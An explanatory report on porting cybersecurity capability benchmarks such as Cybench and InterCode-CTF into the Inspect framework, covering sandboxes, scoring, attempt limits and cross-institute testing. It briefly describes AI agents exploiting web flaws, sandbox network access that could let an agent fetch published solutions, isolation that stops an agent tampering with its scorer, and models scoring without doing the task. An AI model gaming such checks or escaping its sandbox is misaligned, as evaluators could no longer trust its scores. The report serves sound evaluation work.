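# Porting academic cybersecurity benchmarks into shared evaluation frameworks such as Inspect

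## What is a cyber benchmark made of, and what does it mean to port one?

A cyber benchmark is a set of hacking exercises with a fixed scoring method. Researchers use it to measure how well an AI agent can attack computer systems. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, issuing a command and reading the output before issuing the next. University groups wrote several of the best-known benchmarks and published them with their own code for running them. Many people who later want to run the same exercises on newer models and with different agents rewrite the benchmark for a shared evaluation framework (often called a harness in papers), which is software that loads tasks, runs a model on them, scores the results and keeps logs. The rewritten version is called a port. Much of this porting is to Inspect, a framework that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced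 AI models, released as open-source software in May 2024.

### One task and its five parts

Many cyber benchmarks borrow their format from capture-the-flag (CTF) contests, in which human teams hunt for a secret text string, the flag, inside a deliberately weak program or machine. *Language Agents as Hackers*, a 2023 workshop paper by Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues, includes one complete run. The agent receives a compressed disk image, the name of the file that contains the flag, and a hint that a set of forensic tools called the Sleuth Kit may help. It unpacks the image, lists the partitions, and finds that the Linux partition starts at sector 2048. It then searches that partition for the file name, uses the index number it gets back to print the file, and submits the flag.

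Five parts had to work together for that run to produce a score. The task text and files include the description, the disk image and the flag, which is kept out of the agent's reach. The sandbox is the isolated machine where the commands run, here a Docker container (a lightweight virtual computer) with Ubuntu Linux, Python, a compiler and a debugger. Without it, a mistaken command from the model could damage a real system. The agent scaffold is the program around the model. It supplies the opening prompt, extracts the Python or Bash code from each reply, and returns the output or error message. The scorer compares the submitted string with the stored flag. The fifth part is a rule for turning attempts into a score. Yang and colleagues allowed ten turns per task, counted 1 for a correct flag within that limit and 0 otherwise, and reported that GPT-4 solved 40 of 100 tasks.

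Other tasks need more components. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of MOTP, a website that asks for one-time passwords. The agent gets the site's source code, while a separate container runs the live site. One file contains the username and password, and another checks the one-time codes so loosely that it accepts a plain "true" as correct. The agent's copy of the code has a dummy flag and the real one is on the server, so the agent has to carry out the attack to get it. The scoring is also slightly more lenient, since the agent gets the point if the flag appears in a command's output, even if it doesn't submit the flag.

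A port may keep only a benchmark's task text and files and still go by the benchmark's name. Cybench's own results suggest that changing the other parts can affect scores. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the suite with one attempt per task, and 17.5% when Zhang and colleagues counted the best of three attempts. When they then switched to a scaffold that drives a full terminal, still counting the best of three, GPT-4o fell to 10%, while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 17.5% to 20%. On 40 tasks these are gaps of one to three tasks, and luck may account for some of them. Still, a "Cybench score" for GPT-4o could mean any of these three numbers unless the scaffold and the number of attempts are reported with it.

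### The suites that recur

InterCode-CTF is the oldest of the suites. Yang and colleagues took its 100 tasks from picoCTF, a competition for high-school students, and ran them on *InterCode* (2023), a framework for interactive coding tasks. An agent solves a task by submitting the correct flag.

Cybench, from Stanford, has 40 tasks from four professional-level competitions. The fastest human team's time ranged from two minutes to almost 25 hours, depending on the task. The main score is the share of tasks the agent solves without guidance. A second mode splits each task into smaller questions and gives partial credit.

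*CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) reproduces 40 critical vulnerabilities in real web applications. It uses a grading program instead of flags. The program runs beside each application and checks whether the agent has carried out any of eight attacks, such as logging in as the administrator, copying a secret database table or taking the site offline.

Apart Research's *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)* (2024) consists of 15 new flag-based challenges, four of them private. Each model attempted each challenge at least ten times per prompt set-up, and only the set-up that worked best counted.

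Some tasks take much more work to build than others. Two people assembled all 100 InterCode-CTF tasks in six hours. Each CVE-Bench vulnerability took 5 to 24 person-hours, because someone had to get the old software running and then reproduce the attack. Most of that work went into the task files and their servers, and being able to reuse it is the best reason to port a suite instead of writing a new one.

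The scores in the founding papers are now mainly of historical interest. Zhu and colleagues reported that the best agent could exploit up to 13% of the vulnerabilities. By February 2026, according to results collected in *CyberEvolver* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex had reached 90% on version 1.0 of the suite. The version number matters because version 2.0 repaired faults in the scoring and version 2.1.0 changed which attacks count as a success.

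Two company suites serve as comparisons below. Google DeepMind wrote an in-house set of CTF tasks, which *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)* describes as realistic scenarios around web-application flaws and privilege escalation (turning an ordinary account into a powerful one). Meta develops CyberSecEval. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) reports measurements made to support the company's Llama 3 models, and it released every part that did not need manual work. Both suites have ports, but companies differ from university groups in having their own models to test and in not losing contributors when students graduate.

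### The problem that porting was meant to solve

Each of the four research suites came with its own code for starting sandboxes and grading attempts, so anyone who wanted to test a new model on all of them first had to get four separate programs working.

*AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) documented how such arrangements affect published results, using coding and web-browsing benchmarks but no cyber suite. In the first half of 2024, the Princeton group re-ran agents on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and examined evaluations on WebArena, which has 812 tasks on cloned websites. Many of the published HumanEval accuracies were higher than the best of the group's five runs.

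They traced the problems to five causes. First, benchmark scripts often assumed one agent design, so developers with a different design wrote their own scripts. Second, developers adapted benchmarks meant for plain language models inconsistently. Three HumanEval problems lack example tests, for instance, and some teams dropped those problems while another team wrote the missing tests. Third, cost discouraged repeat runs. Running the SWE-Agent scaffold once over SWE-bench, a set of more than 2,000 programming tasks, could cost over $8,000, and few papers gave error bars. Fourth, the test environment could affect results. WebArena's copy of Reddit limits how often a user may post, so posting tasks fail more often when they run back to back. Fifth, some evaluations had bugs, including those of two agents that marked some failed tasks as solved.

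Kapoor and colleagues held benchmark developers mainly responsible and called for a standard framework for agents, because existing frameworks, such as HELM and LM Evaluation Harness, had been adequate only for plain models. A shared framework solves part of what they listed by giving everyone the same agent loop and grader and letting more people spot bugs. It does not make runs cheaper or remove a server's limit on posts.

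There is less evidence for cyber suites, but it supports the same conclusion. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024), from Palisade Research, used its own copy of the InterCode-CTF harness to fix minor technical faults, and left out some tasks as unsolvable. DeepMind had already excluded some tasks. A percentage on "InterCode-CTF" may therefore cover fewer than 100 tasks, and a reader who compares two papers has to check which tasks each one kept.

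The people who built shared tools to fix these problems gave a similar account. In its launch post for *Inspect Cyber*, the UK AI Security Institute complained that each new cyber benchmark meant rewriting the sandbox set-up, the connection to the model and the run scripts, and that the results were hard to reproduce. Allaire, in *Announcing Inspect Evals*, described benchmark code kept inside separate organisations, with duplicated work and no peer review. Neither post gives figures, and both were introducing a product, so they are better evidence of what the builders intended than of how large the problem was.

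### Inspect, Inspect Evals and Inspect Cyber

An evaluation in *Inspect*, the UK AI Security Institute's framework, has a dataset, a solver and a scorer. The dataset is a list of samples, each with an input (the prompt) and a target (the right answer, which for a CTF task is the flag). The solver produces an answer. It can be a single call to the model or a full agent with tools, which are functions the model can call to run shell commands or Python code. The tools act inside a sandbox, usually Docker, although Inspect also supports Kubernetes and several other systems. The scorer grades the answer. Inspect logs the whole run, and a viewer displays the log message by message so readers can check what the agent did. The user picks the model with one command-line option.

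The documentation includes a shortened version of InterCode-CTF, which makes the effect of a port easy to see.

| Part | Original, by Yang and colleagues | Inspect version, by the UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Task text and files | picoCTF descriptions, files and flags | The challenge prompts and files, loaded as a dataset |
| Sandbox | Docker container | Docker container |
| Agent scaffold | Prompt template and a loop that extracts code from the model's text | Inspect's built-in "react" agent with Bash and Python tools |
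| Scorer | Submitted flag must be correct | Flag must appear somewhere in the submitted answer |
| Rule for attempts | Ten turns | Three submissions and 30 messages |

Thirty messages allow roughly fourteen rounds of command and reply, so a model gets somewhat more rounds in the Inspect version than in the original. The Inspect version also limits wrong guesses, while the original let a model keep submitting until its turns ran out. Anyone who runs the port can change these defaults.

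People often confuse Inspect with Inspect Evals. Inspect is the framework, which the Institute now develops with a company called Meridian Labs. Inspect Evals is a separate repository of benchmarks written for that framework. The Institute announced it in November 2024 together with Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute. It included DeepMind's CTF tasks and Cybench from the start, and Allaire promised that a single command would run either of them on any model. Jay, the repository's head of technology and standards, has had to explain in a public comment that the two projects are separate and have different teams. The package listing, UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), adds to the confusion by naming the Institute as author, although Arcadia Impact was running the repository under contract when Jay wrote.

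Inspect Cyber extends Inspect for people who write cyber tasks. It uses two configuration files for each evaluation, one for the evaluation itself and one for the machines it needs. The documentation (UK AI Security Institute, *Inspect Cyber*, 2025) has a citation date of April 2025, and the package listing (UK AI Security Institute, *inspect-cyber 0.1.0*, 2025) shows a release on 8 June 2025.

Inspect runs the Cybench port, Inspect Evals holds its code, and Inspect Cyber defines its tasks. According to the Inspect Evals documentation, users can run any agent written as an Inspect solver, and the score is the simple proportion of challenges solved. The port has 39 tasks, while Stanford's original has 40. In March 2026 the maintainers removed MOTP, the task Zhang and colleagues used as their worked example, because of concerns about its GPL licence, an open-source licence that attaches conditions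 to redistribution. Princeton HAL also hosts Cybench, and its page covers nine agents.

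## How is a cyber benchmark rebuilt inside Inspect?

A port to Inspect keeps a benchmark's tasks and the machines they run on, but replaces the original program that runs the agent. Much of the work is rewriting set-up files in a form that Inspect can read. The porter also has to decide again on tools, limits, flags and network access, which were set in the original code.

### From the Stanford repository to a running command

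Zhang and colleagues supplied the files, servers and flag for each Cybench task, along with a script that solves it. The agent worked in a container running Kali Linux, which comes with hacking tools. On each turn, the model wrote its reflections, its plan and one Bash command as plain text. The Stanford program ran the command, then showed the model the opening prompt and the last three exchanges for the next turn.

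The first Inspect port of Zhang and colleagues' suite had its own set-up code. By November 2025, the maintainers had rebuilt the port on an extension called Inspect Cyber. Before releasing the extension, the UK AI Security Institute had used it in-house for several months on exercises ranging from single CTF tasks to simulated company networks.

Inspect Cyber uses two files for each task. The infrastructure file, normally `compose.yaml`, is an ordinary Docker Compose file that lists the containers and the networks between them, so Stanford's agent container and task servers become entries in it. The evaluation file, `eval.yaml`, holds the task's name, its flag, the location of the infrastructure file and one or more variants. A variant is a version of the task with its own prompt and, if needed, extra files to copy into the agent's container. When a run starts, Inspect Cyber finds the project's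 evaluation files and turns each variant into a separate sample.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Project Structure* page proposes a folder for each task, with subfolders for the infrastructure, the container recipes and the solution script. Tasks can share one agent container, which then sits at the top of the project. The layout is optional, except that no folder may hold two evaluation files. It mainly helps someone who has read one task find their way around the next.

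A container starts from an image, which is a saved copy of a file system with the software already installed. Building an image from its Dockerfile, the file of build instructions, usually downloads packages afresh, so the same Dockerfile can produce a different image a year later or fail to build. The Inspect version of Zhang and colleagues' suite avoids this for its task servers by pulling prebuilt images from a public online registry, so the port depends on that registry staying online. The maintainers also kept the source code, both for reference and because some of its files go into the agent's container during a run. Generality Labs' *exploitbench-eval*, a newer cyber suite written for Inspect, also pins each image by its digest, an identifier computed from the image's contents, so nobody can swap in a different image under the same name.

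After `pip install inspect-evals[cybench]`, one command runs the suite:

`inspect eval inspect_evals/cybench --model openai/gpt-5-nano`

Inspect starts the containers for each task and gives the agent three tools for running Bash commands, running Python code and submitting an answer. Adding `-T eval_names=avatar,back_to_the_past` limits the run to those two tasks.

### Variants and the solution check

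The Cybench port has a "hard" variant, which runs by default and is meant for testing models, and a "solution" variant, which includes a script that solves the task and is meant for checking the task itself. UK AISI's *Configuration Validation* explains this check with a toy task. Inspect Cyber copies the script into the agent's container, where a solver called `verify_solutions` runs it and passes the result to the scorer. The check uses no model, so developers can repeat it after every code change without paying model fees. A score below 100% suggests that something in the set-up is broken.

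Unless developers check that a task can be solved, a broken task looks the same in the results as a weak agent. For example, a change in Kali Linux once made many evaluations that used it impossible to solve. UK AISI points out that developers who ran their solution scripts automatically would have noticed early, while others might not have found out until they tested a model.

A passing solution script shows that one route to the flag works in this sandbox and that the scorer accepts the result, but it can't show that the prompt is right, because the script never reads the prompt. UK AISI's *GDM Dangerous Capabilities*, the documentation for the port of Google DeepMind's in-house tasks, describes a prompt that asked for the administrator's password hash (a scrambled form of the password), although the flag was the password itself. A script that printed the password would have passed. A script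 may also skip a broken step if its author used knowledge that an agent wouldn't have, so UK AISI advises developers to keep solution scripts realistic.

A clean result from the port's solution variants may also not cover all 39 tasks. Zhang and colleagues wrote a solution script for every original task and ran the scripts automatically, but the port has a solution variant only for "each challenge (that has one)".

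### What became of the guided mode

The Inspect version omits Stanford's second mode, in which the agent answers a series of smaller questions on the way to the flag. For MOTP, the password website, the questions included which file held the login details and which operator made the code check too loose. GPT-4o got four of the five right, including the last, which asked for the flag. Zhang and colleagues gave this run a subtask score of 4/5 and a subtask-guided score of 1, because the subtask-guided score counts only the final question. They scored unguided runs separately.

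The Inspect port of Cybench has one score, the proportion of challenges solved, and no documented option for running the subtasks. The leaderboard on the Cybench site still has columns for all three of the benchmark's scores, so a result from Inspect can be compared only with the unguided column.

The maintainers' documentation gives no reason, but the file format suggests one. Each variant has one prompt and leads to one answer, but in a guided run the agent answers several questions in turn, with one submission for each, and remembers its earlier work. A porter would therefore have to write a special solver and scorer.

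CyberGym's difficulty settings were much easier to carry over. This suite, from the University of California, Berkeley, has 1,507 tasks in which the agent must write an input that triggers a known flaw in real software. Each task has four levels, which differ in how much information the agent gets at the start. UK AISI's *CyberGym* makes each level a variant of the task, which gives 6,028 samples.

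The loss matters less for a model that solves most of the suite. Zhang and colleagues added subtasks because many tasks were too hard for the agents of 2024, and partial credit could distinguish between models that would otherwise all have scored zero. When a stronger model fails a task, though, someone now has to read the log to find out how far it got.

### Tools, prompts and limits

The Inspect port of InterCode-CTF uses tool calls, whereas the original extracted code from the model's text. According to UK AISI's *InterCode CTF*, the porters had to change the system prompt for this. They also told the model to reason step by step about each action, as Yang and colleagues had done in one of their experiments. The container follows the original recipe but adds some packages commonly used for these tasks. A failure caused by a missing standard program reveals little about an agent's hacking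 skill, so the additions are easy to defend, but they make the port a different test from the published one.

Limits on the length of a run are awkward to translate because the original benchmarks count steps or turns, while Inspect counts messages. A step normally produces two messages, the model's command and the resulting output, and the opening prompts add about two more to the run. The people who ran the CyberGym port therefore set a limit of 202 messages to match the 100 steps in the CyberGym paper. Yan's *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* gives the limits for Zhang and colleagues' Stanford suite as 15 steps for an unguided task and five for each subtask. In June 2025, the port of that suite allowed 30 messages by default, which is 14 steps by the same arithmetic and close to the original 15. The full InterCode-CTF port, unlike the shortened version in Inspect's documentation,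 allows 50 messages, or about 24 steps, compared with ten turns in the original.

The current documentation for the Cybench port lists no message limit among the suite's own options. Two people can run the same port and give their agents very different amounts of time, so any reported score should come with the limit used.

### Which tasks and flags to publish

The InterCode-CTF port has 78 of the original 100 tasks, because the porters left out 22 that need internet access. The port's name, `gdm_intercode_ctf`, includes Google DeepMind's initials, but its task selection differs from DeepMind's. DeepMind's paper mentions 19 excluded tasks in the main text and 26 in an appendix. UK AISI compared the lists task by task and found that 19 tasks are missing from both versions. DeepMind also dropped seven that run without the internet, and the porters dropped three that DeepMind had kept.

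A CTF task contains its own answer, the flag, and text on public code sites can end up in language models' training data. A later model might then know the flag without having solved the task. For DeepMind's 13 in-house tasks, the porters replaced each flag in the public Dockerfiles with a placeholder and kept the real ones inside the finished images. The scorer reads the flag from the sandbox during the run. Anyone who wants to build the images locally has to make up new flags first and point the infrastructure files at the new images. The placeholders keep the real flags out of text that web crawlers collect, but anyone can still download the images and find the flags inside.

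Porters sometimes write a task and then decide not to release it. In UK AISI's *CyberSecEval 4*, the port of a suite from Meta, eight tasks are public and two are not. One of the two, autonomous uplift, returned made-up feedback to the model's commands instead of running them against a real target. The other, autopatching, could not build and test the software after the model's repair, so nobody could tell whether a patch worked. The code for both stays in the repository for developers. Leaving them out was sensible, because readers could have mistaken their scores for real measurements. As a result, none of the public tasks, which cover subjects such as insecure code, phishing and malware reports, tests an agent against a live target.

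### Combining repeated attempts

A benchmark that runs each task several times needs a rule for combining the results, and the choice of rule can strongly affect the scores. In the Inspect port of *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)*, a task may have several prompts, each of which becomes its own sample. The port runs each sample ten times by default and counts the task as solved if the agent succeeds in at least one run with any of the prompts.

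Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of solving a task on any one try. Its chance of at least one success in ten independent tries is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If Inspect averages the ten tries instead, the expected score is 20%. A user can switch to averaging by accident, because changing the number of epochs makes Inspect take the average unless the command also includes `--epochs-reducer at_least_1`.

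For its paper, DeepMind also ran each task ten times and counted it as solved if any run succeeded. The port keeps the ten runs as epochs, but its documentation describes the score as a simple accuracy, so anyone who wants the paper's scoring rule would need to check which rule Inspect applies.

### Sandboxes and network access

The Cybench port can run its containers in Docker or in Kubernetes, a system for managing containers across many machines. With Docker, the agent has unrestricted network access, so it can install missing tools, but it can also look for published solutions or contact machines unrelated to the test. Inspect therefore won't start the Docker version until the user sets `CYBENCH_ACKNOWLEDGE_RISKS=1`. With Kubernetes, the user can choose which domains the agent may reach. The Kubernetes version needs an extra package, which can read the existing Docker configuration, so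 the porters did not have to describe every task twice.

The default sandbox for the port of Zhang and colleagues' suite was Kubernetes in June 2025 but had changed to Docker by November. An outdated sentence in the port's documentation still gives Kubernetes as the default, although the option is set to Docker, so it is safer to name the sandbox in the command.

The CyberGym port gives the agent no internet access. It uses four containers: one for the agent, one for the vulnerable program, one for the repaired program, and one that passes the agent's submissions to both programs. The agent shares a network only with this last container, so it can't tamper with the programs that decide its score. The agent also can't install software, so it has only the security tools already in its container.

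### How volunteers did the work in 2025

*Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes eight months of work on Inspect Evals, by the end of which the repository held more than 70 evaluations. The maintainers kept a list of candidate benchmarks, each with a priority and a difficulty score. They looked for benchmarks that researchers already cited, that came from a major lab or an academic group, and that were hard enough to separate the best models. They preferred agent tasks to plain questions, and wanted a clear method and existing results to compare with. They also favored benchmarks that filled gaps in the collection.

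Volunteers then did much of the porting in five-week cohorts, with one technical project manager for every five to ten engineers. After an onboarding week, each volunteer wrote a Benchmark Development Plan that set out the scope, the method, the scoring and how to verify the result. The manager and another volunteer reviewed the plan before any coding began. The plan would be a natural place to settle the questions above, such as which tasks to leave out or how to combine repeat runs. The volunteers submitted draft code for review and worked in pairs to check each other's ports on part of the data. The final submission included an evaluation report, normally with scores within 5% of the published ones. People outside the cohorts could pick up suggested benchmarks on GitHub and follow a written contribution guide.

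Automated tests ran on every contribution, including tests of any custom tool or scorer. These covered only basic functions, so people also ran each port from start to finish by hand, and had to do so again when the code changed. Reviewers read logs to make sure a leading model or a human could complete the tasks. This let them catch broken tools that held a model back and cases where a model scored without doing the task.

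Reading logs is especially important for cyber suites. Many have only a few dozen tasks of very different kinds, and an agent may solve none of the ones a volunteer can afford to run. A score of zero could then mean either that the port is broken or that the benchmark is hard. When an agent solved none of the tasks that were run, Abbas and colleagues required contributors to read the logs and rule out obvious, fixable faults. They designed this process themselves, and they don't report how many errors each stage caught or treat cyber suites separately, so their account is better evidence of what contributors had to do than of how well it worked.

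### The cyber suites available in Inspect

The index in UK AISI's *Evals* lists 14 cyber suites, but its sample counts can mislead. It lists 13 samples for 3CB, while the port's own page lists 11 tasks, presumably because some tasks have more than one prompt. The original 3CB has 15 tasks, and removing the four private ones also leaves 11. When a suite has several parts, the index may count only one. It lists 1,000 samples for CyberSecEval 4, but the suite's eight public tasks have 7,883 in total. For UK AISI's *CyberMetric*, a port of a multiple-choice test of security knowledge by Tihanyi and colleagues, it lists 80 questions, which is the smallest of the port's four sets.

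Six of the 14 benchmarks are less like the hacking suites or lack a clear original count to compare with. They are two earlier versions of CyberSecEval; two sets of security questions, SecQA and SEvenLLM; CTI-REALM, which tests whether a model can turn threat reports into detection rules; and BinaryAudit, which hides backdoors in compiled programs. The other eight compare with their originals as follows.

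| Suite | Original authors | Original size | Size in Inspect | Main changes or choices in the port |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Zhang and colleagues, Stanford | 40 tasks | 39 tasks | Tool calls replace text commands; no guided mode; one task removed over its licence |
| InterCode-CTF | Yang and colleagues | 100 tasks | 78 tasks | Tool calls, a new prompt and extra packages; tasks that need the internet left out |
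| In-house CTF | Google DeepMind | 13 tasks | 13 tasks | Placeholders for flags in public files |
| 3CB | Apart Research | 15 tasks, four of them private | 11 tasks | Original rules for communication between model and sandbox dropped |
| CVE-Bench | Zhu and colleagues | 40 vulnerabilities | 40 vulnerabilities | None in the number of tasks |
| CyberGym | University of California, Berkeley | 1,507 tasks | 1,507 tasks at four levels | Levels became variants; no internet access for the agent |
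| CyberSecEval 4 | Meta | At least ten kinds of task | Eight kinds of task | Two prototypes held back; data fixed to one version |
| CyberMetric | Tihanyi and colleagues | Sets of 80, 500, 2,000 and 10,000 questions | The same four sets | None in the number of questions |

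## What do government institutes and outside evaluators gain from a shared version?

A shared version of a benchmark saves evaluators work, because they no longer have to connect every agent to every test by hand. It also lets organisations in different countries run the same test and compare the results. The evidence for the saved work is a simple count of the connections needed, along with reports from users. Published scores are only partial evidence that results are comparable.

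### Fewer connections to build

If every cyber suite has its own code for running agents, a team that wants to run 8 agents on 10 suites has to write 80 connections, one for each pair. In a shared framework, it writes 18, one for each suite and one for each agent. In general, m benchmarks and n agents need on the order of m × n integrations when developers connect them in pairs, and m + n when they use a common interface (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*).

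The saving, mn − (m + n), equals (m − 1)(n − 1) − 1, so it grows quickly as both numbers grow and disappears when either is 1. A team with 10 suites and one agent would write 10 connections by hand and 11 through a framework. With two suites and two agents, it would write four either way. A team with 10 suites and 8 agents that added an eleventh suite would write eight new connections by hand but only one through the framework.

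The rule counts all connections equally, but some take longer to write than others. A port has to work with agents that the porter has never seen, so it probably needs more care than a quick script for one agent. In the example, the saving would disappear if each shared connection took 80/18, or about 4.4, times as long to write as a direct one. Reviewing ports also takes time. Shi and colleagues' reviewers left more than 10,000 comments on just over 80 ports, or roughly 125 per port. The rule also holds only if the common interface supports everything important in a benchmark, and it did not support Cybench's guided mode.

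Shi and colleagues used Harbor, another shared framework, which its developers first wrote for Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. By May 2026 Harbor supported 22 agents and more than 80 benchmarks, most of them outside cybersecurity. The group ran four agent scaffolds on 54 of the benchmarks. This took 58 integrations, one for each scaffold and each benchmark, rather than one for each of the 216 pairs. They judged that integrating every pair separately would have been hard. That is plausible, but they didn't try it, so the hours saved are unknown. Running the models still cost more than $300,000.

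Having so many suites in one format let the group study how many tasks an evaluator needs to run. Running three representative tasks from a benchmark usually ranked 16 combinations of model and scaffold in nearly the same order as running the full set, with an average rank correlation of 0.92, where 1 means an identical order. For CyberGym, the suite about triggering known software flaws, the correlation was only 0.75 because its tasks are more varied, so shortening it to save money would lose more information than shortening most of the other suites.

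Organisations that share their ports save work that the m + n rule leaves out. If three institutes each port the same ten suites for their own use, they write 30 ports in total. If they divide the suites among themselves and publish the ports, they write ten.

### Comparing results between institutes

Two institutes that use the same kind of agent still can't compare their results if they run different tasks. In December 2024, the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI) and its British counterpart (UK AISI) tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release. Both used the same basic agent design with similar tools (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). But US AISI ran the 40 Cybench tasks, while UK AISI ran 47 challenges of its own choosing, 32 of them private.

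On Cybench, o1 solved 45% of the tasks in at least one of ten attempts, compared with 35% for the best earlier model. On the easiest group of British tasks, o1 solved 79% and the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 90%. The second difference was within the margin of error, so the two results may not conflict, but readers can't tell because the tasks were different.

The main attempt to run the same tests at several institutes was the third joint testing exercise of an international network of government AI institutes. The network published the first results when it met in Vancouver in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gave the full account in January 2026. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led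 one on cybersecurity. The purpose of the exercise was to learn how to test agents, and the scores were secondary.

In the cyber strand, UK AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia ran Cybench and InterCode-CTF on two open models, labelled Model E and Model F in the report. They used all 40 Cybench tasks and 79 InterCode-CTF tasks, one more than in the Inspect port described above. UK AISI suggested code that translated each model's output into Inspect's standard messages and tool calls.

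The institutes began with baseline runs meant to ensure that their set-ups were consistent. Each model attempted each task ten times with Bash and Python tools and an allowance of 2.5 million tokens (words or pieces of words) per attempt. The temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, was 0.7. Each institute then changed different settings, one at a time. Colleagues from Canada, Kenya and South Korea joined them to analyse the results.

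| Setting | Values tried | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.55, 0.85, 1.00 and 1.15 | Model E did worse at high values; Model F changed little |
| Attempts per task | 10, with other numbers extrapolated | Uncertainty fell over the first five attempts, then levelled off |
| Token limit | 2.5 million and 5 million, with other limits extrapolated | Doubling the limit produced almost no extra successes |
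| Prompt | Two versions with added reasoning instructions | No significant effect |
| Tools | No Python tool, or no Bash tools | No significant effect on scores, but much higher token use |

The choice of benchmark mattered far more than any of these settings. In the baseline for the prompt experiments, run at a temperature of 1.0, Model E succeeded in 67.5% of InterCode-CTF attempts but only 10.5% of Cybench attempts. Model F's rates were 56.5% and 8.2%. Both alternative prompts lowered the InterCode-CTF scores, to about 62% for Model E and to 55.6% and 50.8% for Model F. However, the statistical model that combined the experiments showed no significant effect from prompts. With only two alternative prompts and wide error margins, a modest effect could easily have gone undetected.

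Removing a tool had little effect on scores because the agents found ways around it. Without the Python tool, they started Python from Bash, and without Bash they ran shell commands from Python. But working around the missing Python tool raised token use on InterCode-CTF about 13-fold for Model E and 120-fold for Model F. Two institutes with different tools could therefore publish similar scores while spending very different amounts on tokens.

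Across repeated attempts at the 79 InterCode-CTF tasks, Model E solved 39 tasks in some attempts but not in others, and Model F did the same on 45. Two institutes that tested the same model with identical set-ups and one attempt per task would therefore get different results on many tasks by chance. Going from five attempts to ten didn't reduce the uncertainty much further, so five would have been enough for these two models.

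A larger token limit did not help either model much. Model E used up its allowance in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, but it solved almost nothing more when the testers doubled the limit, because it had been repeating itself. Model F tended to stop early and reached the limit in only 19% of its failures. The testers did not run Model F on Cybench with a 5-million-token limit, so the effect of a higher limit there is unknown.

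The published findings on temperature contradict each other. In the detailed analysis, Model E is the sensitive model, with its average InterCode-CTF score falling by about 39% between the lowest and highest temperatures. The list of key findings in the same report names Model F instead, as does the summary in UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. The detailed figures are the better guide, so the labels are probably swapped in the summaries. The difference in sensitivity may also be due to the settings rather than the models, because Model F's settings excluded unlikely words from its output at every temperature, while Model E's did not.

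### What the joint exercise left open

Comparing baseline scores from each site would be the first way to check whether institutes can trust each other's numbers, but the published analysis divides the scores by model, benchmark and setting, not by institute. The baseline runs were a sensible precaution, but without separate scores for each institute, readers can't tell how closely the UK, the EU and Australia agreed.

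This gap is more serious because each institute changed different settings, so a difference between sites could look like the effect of a setting. If one site's sandboxes had slower network connections, for example, its scores might be lower for reasons unrelated to the temperature or the prompt. Comparing each experiment with a baseline from the same site would deal with this, as would running a few of the same experiments at all three sites.

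The low Cybench scores also limit what the results can show. If a model succeeds in only about 10% of attempts, a change of settings can't lower its score much. The same change might matter more for a model that solves most of the suite. Seah and colleagues warned that a low token limit could hold back more capable models, and that their two models might not represent others.

Some failures came from the test environment. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 40% of Model F's failed InterCode-CTF attempts and 13% of Model E's. In one task that neither model solved, the agent could not download a file that opened normally in a web browser. In a shared version, a fault like this affects every user, but one person can repair it for all of them.

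All three institutes used the same implementation of Cybench, so the exercise was roughly a test of whether several institutes could run the same code and work on the results together, which they did. It did not test whether that implementation gives the same scores as Stanford's original or a port in another framework. UK AISI called the exercise the largest the network had run so far.

### How one version of Cybench travelled

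The implementation they used came from CAISI. Its history shows how a port can spread, although part of it depends on one person's account. In a joint report on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) wrote that US AISI had changed the public Cybench code to use agents based on Inspect and had fixed bugs in some of the challenges. They did not say which repository that code came from. In a statement that Arcadia Impact published in September 2025, Michael Schmatz of UK AISI's cyber team said CAISI had based its version on the public one in Inspect Evals.

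If that is right, the tasks went from Stanford to the public port in Inspect Evals, from there to the US government, and then to the UK, the EU and Australia for the joint exercise. Each group could start from the previous group's work instead of Stanford's code. CAISI also published its version, so others could see its changes.

Early tests by US AISI provide a rough check on how stable scores were within one institute. In November 2024, it reported average Cybench success rates for four models, with ten attempts per task and a limit of 100 messages. A month later, in the o1 report, it gave new figures for the same four. The October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 26.5% to 29.8%, the June version from 25.3% to 26.2%, and GPT-4o from 19.0% to 21.0%. OpenAI's o1-preview stayed at 25.8%.

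The scores changed by zero to three points, which barely affected the ranking of the models, but the changes may not be pure chance. All four models did better on one web task, back-to-the-past, where GPT-4o went from two successes in ten to four and the other three models reached ten out of ten. An improvement shared by every model seems more likely to come from a change in the task or the agent's tools than from luck. Even within one institute, evaluators therefore need to record which code version produced each score.

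CAISI's best-known use of its version came in September 2025, when NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four US models on 19 benchmarks. The gap was widest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the best US model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. In December, CAISI again listed cyber scores for most of these models and added Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

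| Model | Cybench (%) | CVE-Bench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-5 | 73.5 | 65.6 |
| OpenAI gpt-oss | 49.5 | 42.2 |
| Anthropic Opus 4 | 46.9 | 66.7 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 40.0 | 50.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 40.0 | 36.7 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 35.5 | 36.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 16.7 | 26.7 |

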